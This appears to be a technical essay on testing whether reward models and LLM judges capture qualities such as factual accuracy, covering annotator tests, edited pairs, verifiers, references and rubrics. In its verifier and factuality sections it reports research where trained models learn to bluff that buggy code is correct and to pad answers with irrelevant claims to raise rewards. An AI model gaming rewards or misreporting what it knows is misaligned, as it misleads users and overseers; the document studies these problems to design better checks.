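Reward models are less accurate when they have to find the relevant preferences in a long profile. In *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a profile contains about 200 statements of a person's values, taken from the World Values Survey, and four style preferences. Given the full profile, the best of six models chose the matching answer less than 75% of the time. Accuracy was over 99% with only the relevant preferences, partly because the researchers kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The drop still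 shows that irrelevant information about a user can reduce accuracy.

Ghate and colleagues also tested cases where one answer matched a user's preferred style and another matched the user's values, without indicating which mattered more. All six models tended to follow style. If a religious user liked short answers, for example, the models would usually favour a short answer that conflicted with the user's beliefs over a long one that respected them. A chatbot trained with such a model might give each user the right tone and length but much the same opinions.

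### Where the reader is the best judge

For some requests, the reader's reaction is the whole benefit. Someone who asks for a joke wants to be amused, and no verifier can establish that the joke was funny if that person didn't laugh. The same is true of a bedtime story, a more tactful wording for a message, or a choice between two names for a boat. Pairwise comparisons suit these requests because voters have all they need to judge once they finish reading.

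Comparisons can also capture whether an answer addresses the request. In the PRISM ratings, each standard deviation of similarity in meaning between the response and the prompt was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher, a larger difference than for any other measured feature except length. The person who wrote the prompt is usually the best judge of whether the response addresses it. But someone who asks for a wedding speech can only partly judge the result, because the speech has to work for the guests.

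Many answers have both immediate and later benefits. Before leaving, a visitor to Cairo can say which of two itineraries sounds more enjoyable and which is easier to follow, and a developer can reasonably train on both judgements. The visitor can't tell whether an itinerary works until after the trip. A developer can test this by randomly assigning visitors different itineraries and comparing how their days went, so no visitor has to try both.

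## Telling when a quality needs an outside check

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on preference labels held out of its training. A high score on these labels doesn't show that the model has learned any particular quality. Suppose the responses differ in factual accuracy in 10% of the held-out pairs, and a reward model correctly predicts 75% of the labels in the other 90%. If it also correctly predicts 75% of the labels where accuracy differs, its overall score is 75%. If it ignores accuracy and gets half of those labels right by chance, its overall score is 72.5%. Many other differences between two reward models could produce a gap that small.

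Held-out labels also repeat the annotators' mistakes. If annotators miss most errors and the wrong answers are more polished, the correct answer might win only 30% of comparisons. A reward model that always scored the correct answer higher would then match 30% of these labels, while one that scored only polish would match 70% and so have the higher held-out accuracy.

To find out whether preference labels encode a quality, a developer needs gold labels for that quality. The seven tests below start with the pairs and the annotators, because a failure there can spare the developer from training a reward model.

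### Tests of the labels

The first test is whether the quality varies within pairs. The developer collects gold labels for both responses in a random sample of pairs and counts the pairs in which one response is better. The count can be low for factual accuracy. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked about 87% of answers to questions from a commercial search engine as correct. If both responses in a pair were drawn independently from answers like these, about 23% of pairs (2 × 0.87 × 0.13) would contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The real share is probably lower, because two responses to the same question tend to be both correct or both incorrect.

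If none of 300 sampled pairs differ in the quality, the true share of pairs that do is probably below 1%. A set of 100,000 labels would then contain fewer than 1,000 that are relevant to the quality, and the developer would do better to deliberately generate pairs that differ in it.

Next, the developer takes the pairs that differ and checks how often annotators pick the better response. The developer can also ask a separate group directly which response is more accurate. If both groups are right about 50% of the time, annotators can't tell. If the group asked directly is right 85% of the time and the other group only 55%, annotators can find the errors but either don't look for them or give them little weight, and new instructions may be enough.

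A checker's overall accuracy can hide its failures. In Ma and colleagues' data, someone who marked every answer correct would be right 87% of the time without catching any errors, so the developer should count caught errors separately from correctly accepted answers. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) warn in *No Free Labels* that an LLM judge with high overall agreement with people can still struggle on questions it couldn't have answered itself.

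The third test is whether labels change when annotators have more time, better tools or more expertise. The developer randomly assigns annotators to work under the usual conditions, with extra time or with source passages, and adds a group of experts. Every group labels the same pairs. If source passages bring ordinary annotators up to the experts' level, the developer can keep those annotators and supply the passages. If only the experts do well, the other annotators lack the knowledge they need to judge the pairs.

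All the groups should work during the same period. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided workers improved between rounds, so anyone comparing unaided workers from the first round with aided workers from the second would have mistaken the effect of practice for an effect of the tool. The researchers avoided this by running a new unaided group in each round. If one tool fails, another may still help. In the same study, search results alone made no significant difference to workers' accuracy, but search results with selected quotations did.

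For the fourth test, annotators judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the two responses in swapped positions. Repeats help to separate noise from lasting disagreement, and they also limit how accurate the labels can be. If annotators repeat their choice with frequency a, and the second choice doesn't depend on remembering the first, the share of picks that match the gold labels can be at most

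(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.6, the labels can match any gold standard at most 72% of the time. But a high repeat rate doesn't show that the labels are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

These tests use many gold labels, and developers often hope to replace most of them with a language model's judgements, using a small gold sample to correct the model's biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judging model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

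### Edits to the facts and edits to the style

The fifth test measures whether the reward model's score changes between the two responses in a minimal-edit pair. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built 7,200 such pairs of long answers for *Long-form RewardBench*. They inserted false statements or harmful phrases into one copy of a response, and similar but true or harmless text at the same points in the other, so both copies had the same length and much the same style.

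GPT-4o, used as a judge, missed more errors as responses grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it did worst with errors in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length, but it caught errors near the end more often than those near the beginning. A developer who tested this reward model only with errors in the last paragraph would therefore overestimate how well it catches errors.

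A developer can also edit style for comparison. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a version that removes surface features, such as formatting or extra words, from the chosen response while keeping its content and leaving the rejected response unchanged. The developer records how much the chosen response's lead changes and how often the rejected response overtakes it. If the reward model scores content, changing the layout should barely affect its scores, while changing a fact should affect them a lot.

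Passing the style test isn't enough, because a judge that ignores edits that shouldn't matter can also ignore edits that should. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research showing this pattern.

### An invented case with 200 pairs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer takes 200 correct answers to history questions and changes one fact in a copy of each, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The reward model scores the correct answer higher in 124 of the 200 pairs, or 62%. The 95% margin of error is

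1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.067

so the true rate for errors of this kind is probably between 55% and 69%. The range excludes 50%, which means that the reward model does detect some of the errors. If it is right whenever it detects an error and half the time otherwise, it detects 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24% of them. The margin of error puts that figure anywhere from 11% to 37%.

Ordinary annotators pick the correct answer in 108 of the 200 pairs, or 54%, with a margin of 7 points. That result is consistent with both chance and a true rate of 60%. To tell a true rate of 54% from chance, the developer would need about 600 pairs. A second group of annotators, who see a source passage with each pair, pick the correct answer in 168 pairs, or 84%. The 30-point difference is far larger than its margin of about 9 points. Most of the first group's failures therefore came from missing evidence, although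 the passages may also have reminded the second group that accuracy mattered.

The reward model did 8 points better than the annotators without passages, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the reward model may be no better. If the difference is real, the reward model might be using facts from its original language model.

The developer also finds that the correct answer scores an average of 0.15 points higher than the wrong one, with a margin of error of 0.07. Adding headings to the same answers raises their scores by 0.45 points. A wrong answer with headings therefore beats a plain correct one by about 0.30 points on average, and training on this score would encourage headings more than correct dates. The developer needs an outside check for facts of this kind.

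The reward model lowers the score more often when an error is in the second half of an answer. It gets 70 of 100 such pairs right, compared with 54 of 100 when the error is in the first half. The difference is 16 points with a margin of error of 13, so it is probably real but could be very small. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many pairs.

Even the 62% is probably too optimistic for errors a language model makes on its own. While building their factuality test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models performed worst when all the wrong responses contained natural errors instead of deliberate ones. A developer can use edited pairs to isolate the effect of one fact, then repeat the test with a sample of natural errors.

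### Selection against a gold measure

The sixth test is whether best-of-n selection raises the gold measure along with the reward. The developer gets gold labels for the reward model's picks and for the responses it passed over. A useful summary is

recovery = (gold score of picks − gold score of random responses) / (gold score of best responses − gold score of random responses)

Suppose 60% of random responses are accurate, and a perfect selector could reach 90%. If the reward model's picks are accurate 66% of the time, the model has achieved 6 of the possible 30 percentage points of improvement, or 20%.

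Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an LLM judge on 5,000 Arena prompts with four responses each. Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but using them to pick the best response to each prompt recovered only 21% of the possible gain. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get good responses from nearly every model. Among responses to the same prompt, where selection happens, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

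The developer should repeat the test with larger values of n. If the reward keeps rising while the gold measure levels off, the reward model has no more useful information about the quality. If the gold measure falls, the reward model gives high scores to something that displaces the quality, and stronger selection will reduce the quality further. As with benchmark scores, a good result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

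### A reference answer as a test

In the seventh test, the same judge, either a person or a language model, compares responses with and without seeing a correct reference answer. If the verdicts match the gold labels more often with the reference, the judge had lacked knowledge that the reference supplied.

If a judge's verdicts don't change when it is given a reference answer, it may already have known the answer, or it may be ignoring the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) separated these possibilities by swapping in a wrong reference. They told 13 language models to mark an answer correct only if it matched the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time with the original references, but 49.8% when the researchers replaced each one with another answer of the same type. GPT-5's rate dropped only from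 97.6% to 95.3%.

The drop nearly vanished when the swapped reference matched what the judge already believed. The judges could apparently follow the instructions but relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. Resisting even a false reference is a problem because developers supply references mainly for cases where the judge's knowledge may be wrong or out of date. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

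### Exact answers, unit tests and proof checkers

When these tests show that comparisons miss a quality, a verifier is the most direct replacement, but each kind has a limit. Matching an answer to a known solution doesn't check the reasoning, and unit tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, but a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

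Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* that rewards from verifiers can still teach a model to bluff. They asked language models whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running it. It could also answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. If a model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it is also rewarded for giving that answer on every buggy program that the tests miss.

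Suppose "correct" pays b, a working counterexample pays r, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. The training method reinforces answers that score above the average for their group. In a group of n answers of which k are bluffs, the bluff's expected advantage over that average is

((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

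Training therefore favours honesty on these programs only if pr is greater than b. One of the coding models found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, which makes p 0.735. If b is 1, r must then be greater than 1/0.735, or about 1.36.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold with two coding models, several versions of a logic task and a set of school mathematics problems. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, though some coding runs came close early on and were still recovering when training ended. Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered, because practice made the models' honest attempts more successful. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the real checker stayed mostly honest or became so again, while none did when the honest verdict was rewarded at random at the model's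 starting success rate.

Increasing the reward for honesty works only up to a point. The two coding models initially recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. Those shares were 79% and 78% when pr was twice b, but fell to 45% and 52% when pr was three times b, because the models had learned to call too many programs buggy.

The same arithmetic applies to a reward meant to discourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, then a model that is right with probability p gets a higher expected score by answering only if λ is below p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.3. A much larger penalty can train the model to answer "I don't know" even when it would probably be right.

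In one version of the logic task, a probe trained before reinforcement learning could still separate the two kinds of case in the models that had learned to bluff, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models had therefore learned to misreport a distinction they still represented internally.

These were small models, and the researchers deliberately left some verdicts unchecked to represent bugs that tests miss. In practice, good tests would catch many of those bugs, so models would gain less from bluffing. Where the task allows it, the best remedy is to reward only answers that the checker can confirm. On the logic task, both verdicts can be proved, and models trained with this reward gave the honest verdict 90% to 99.5% of the time.

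### Checking claims against sources

Developers can rarely compare a long factual answer with one exact solution, but they can split it into claims and check each one against a source. Access to the source can matter more than the quality of the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the same judge noticed the mistake once it could read the passages.

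The researchers compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one collection of labelled claims, the worst judge with the source clearly beat the best one without it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims accepted, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing scores 0.5. In one test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% as many errors as the whole source.

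Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make a response worse. In a test of instruction following, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%.

Even with the source, a judge can confuse whether an answer matches it with whether the answer is true. Ma and colleagues give the example of a document that dates the publication of *1984* to 1949, and an answer claiming that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949, when he had written it the year before. They trained a reward model to decide first whether each sentence matches the documents, then whether it is true. It scored 0.34 on F1, which reaches 1 only if a model flags every wrong sentence and nothing else. A model trained on sentence labels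 without these steps scored 0.32, and one trained on whole-answer labels scored 0.26. All three scores are low, but when the researchers used the two-step model in training, together with another that rewarded usefulness, the answers' correctness improved by up to 30%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison, reported less encouraging results. It reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual and applied them all to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None substantially improved on the model without this training. The method with the highest precision on biographies (the share of claims with support) achieved it by writing roughly one sentence per person.

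Another method used a reward whose main term was

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in the response and S is the number that the evidence supports. A biography with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true statements about the person's home town, it earns 18/21, or 0.86, although the biography is no more accurate and the reader has more to skip. The reward did include a separate term for relevance, but that term had little effect. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained this way, and they were about as common in long answers from the other models.

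The checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and the automatic checker matched their agreed labels on 84% (κ = 0.65). Where they had independently agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The checker treats a true claim as false when it can't find supporting evidence, so a reward based on the checker could discourage true statements about obscure subjects. Switching the evidence from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

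The comparison doesn't rule out the five methods, because Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, with a smaller budget than the original researchers used, and in one case with a tenth of the original steps. But the problem with irrelevant claims follows from the formula, and more training would give a model more opportunity to exploit it.

### Reference answers for LLM judges

Many questions have good answers that people can word in too many ways for a program to recognise, but a language model can compare an answer with a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models reference answers written by the stronger GPT-4o and detailed instructions for using them. The models agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt that had no references. Simpler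 prompts that only included the reference reached 74% to 75%, so the instructions accounted for much of the gain.

The quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge given better references agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did when it was given references written by a language model.

References are less suitable when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from reading the article, possibly because the judge treated legitimate differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

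The best direct comparison with experts comes from medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), six medical experts and a language model judged answers to open-ended exam questions, and both could see the official answer. On 743 valid judgements, the model's agreement with the experts was κ = 0.649, or about 84% raw agreement given how many answers each side accepted. On a smaller set of shared questions, the experts agreed with one another much more closely (κ = 0.921), but only after the researchers excluded one expert as an outlier.

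A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers matched the reference but added something wrong, or used medical terms that don't exist. Others were based on a reasonable reading of the question that the exam writers hadn't intended. According to Lasik and colleagues, the language model relied more on overlap with the reference, while the experts paid more attention to clinically important errors. The model accepted 270 answers and the experts 220, so a chatbot trained on the model's judgments would be rewarded for some answers that doctors would reject.

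A judge with references can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted only the remaining 0.9%, which they rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were right but less detailed than the official one. The human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant laws, agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88). The researchers argue that people could grade reliably even without legal training. For questions like these, a good reference may let a developer use ordinary annotators instead of lawyers.

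### What a rubric leaves out

Some qualities have no reference answer but have recognisable parts. Physicians can write a rubric listing what a reply about chest pain must include, and a judge can then check each item. The rubric gives credit for an important warning whose absence a hurried reader might not notice. It also lets developers set the weight of each item in advance, as they do with written safety rules.

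A rubric's main weakness is that it rewards only what somebody wrote down. A rubric for day trips might give points for train times, costs and a place to eat. If nobody thought of opening days, a plan that ends at a closed museum can get full marks. Lin and colleagues' study of business proposals suggests that experts often can't put everything they look for into words.

Rubrics written by language models have the same weakness. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write a rubric for each prompt and then use it to choose the best response. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The researchers had another language model classify the causes of a sample of failures. It attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were rigid or didn't fit the task. The Qwen model wrote each rubric before seeing the responses,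 so it had no information about which differences would matter.

Guidance based on actual choices worked better. Yue and colleagues gave a stronger model 100 examples per subject with known correct choices and had it write general instructions for judging that subject. The Qwen model reached 70.5% with these instructions on new examples from the same benchmark. Some of the gain may come from learning what this benchmark counts as correct, especially in safety, where accuracy rose from 69.6% to 93.3%. The result still suggests that a developer could improve a rubric written by experts by showing them pairs of responses that both got full marks, asking which is better and why, and adding the reasons that keep coming up.

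Using several LLM judges doesn't fill a gap in the rubric, and it may not remove ordinary mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that one judging model made on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. Three other models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent, so a majority vote among such judges will often confirm the mistake.

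### Choosing a signal for each quality

The table lists the simplest signal likely to capture each common quality. In an assisted comparison, a person chooses between two responses with the help of source passages, a way to run code or similar aids. Evaluating a single response often requires more than one signal.

| Quality | Signal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Humour, tone and ease of reading | Comparison by the intended reader | One score averages over different tastes |
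| Whether the response addresses the request | Comparison by the person who asked | Others may misread what the person wanted |
| Whether a document supports a short answer | Assisted comparison | Annotators don't read the passage |
| Whether an interactive program looks and behaves as intended | Assisted comparison, with the program running | Faults that appear only with unusual input |
| A fact with one correct answer | Reference | The reference is out of date, or the judge ignores it |
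| Facts in a long answer | Verifier that checks each claim | True but irrelevant claims, and true claims without evidence |
| The final answer to a calculation | Verifier with the exact answer | Correct answers from invalid reasoning |
| Validity of a formal proof | Verifier (proof checker) | The formal statement doesn't match the problem |
| Validity of a proof in ordinary language | Rubric and reference solution | Experts disagree about gaps in the argument |
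| Whether code gives the right output | Verifier (unit tests) | Bugs that the tests miss |
| Professional advice | Rubric written by experts | Important points that nobody listed |
| Compliance with a safety policy | Rubric | The judge doesn't recognise a dangerous detail |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Verifier with a proper scoring rule | No correct answer to score against |
| Truthful reports of an agent's own actions | Verifier that reads the full record | Actions missing from the record |
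| Benefit that appears later | Comparison after the outcome | Simulated outcomes that differ from real ones |
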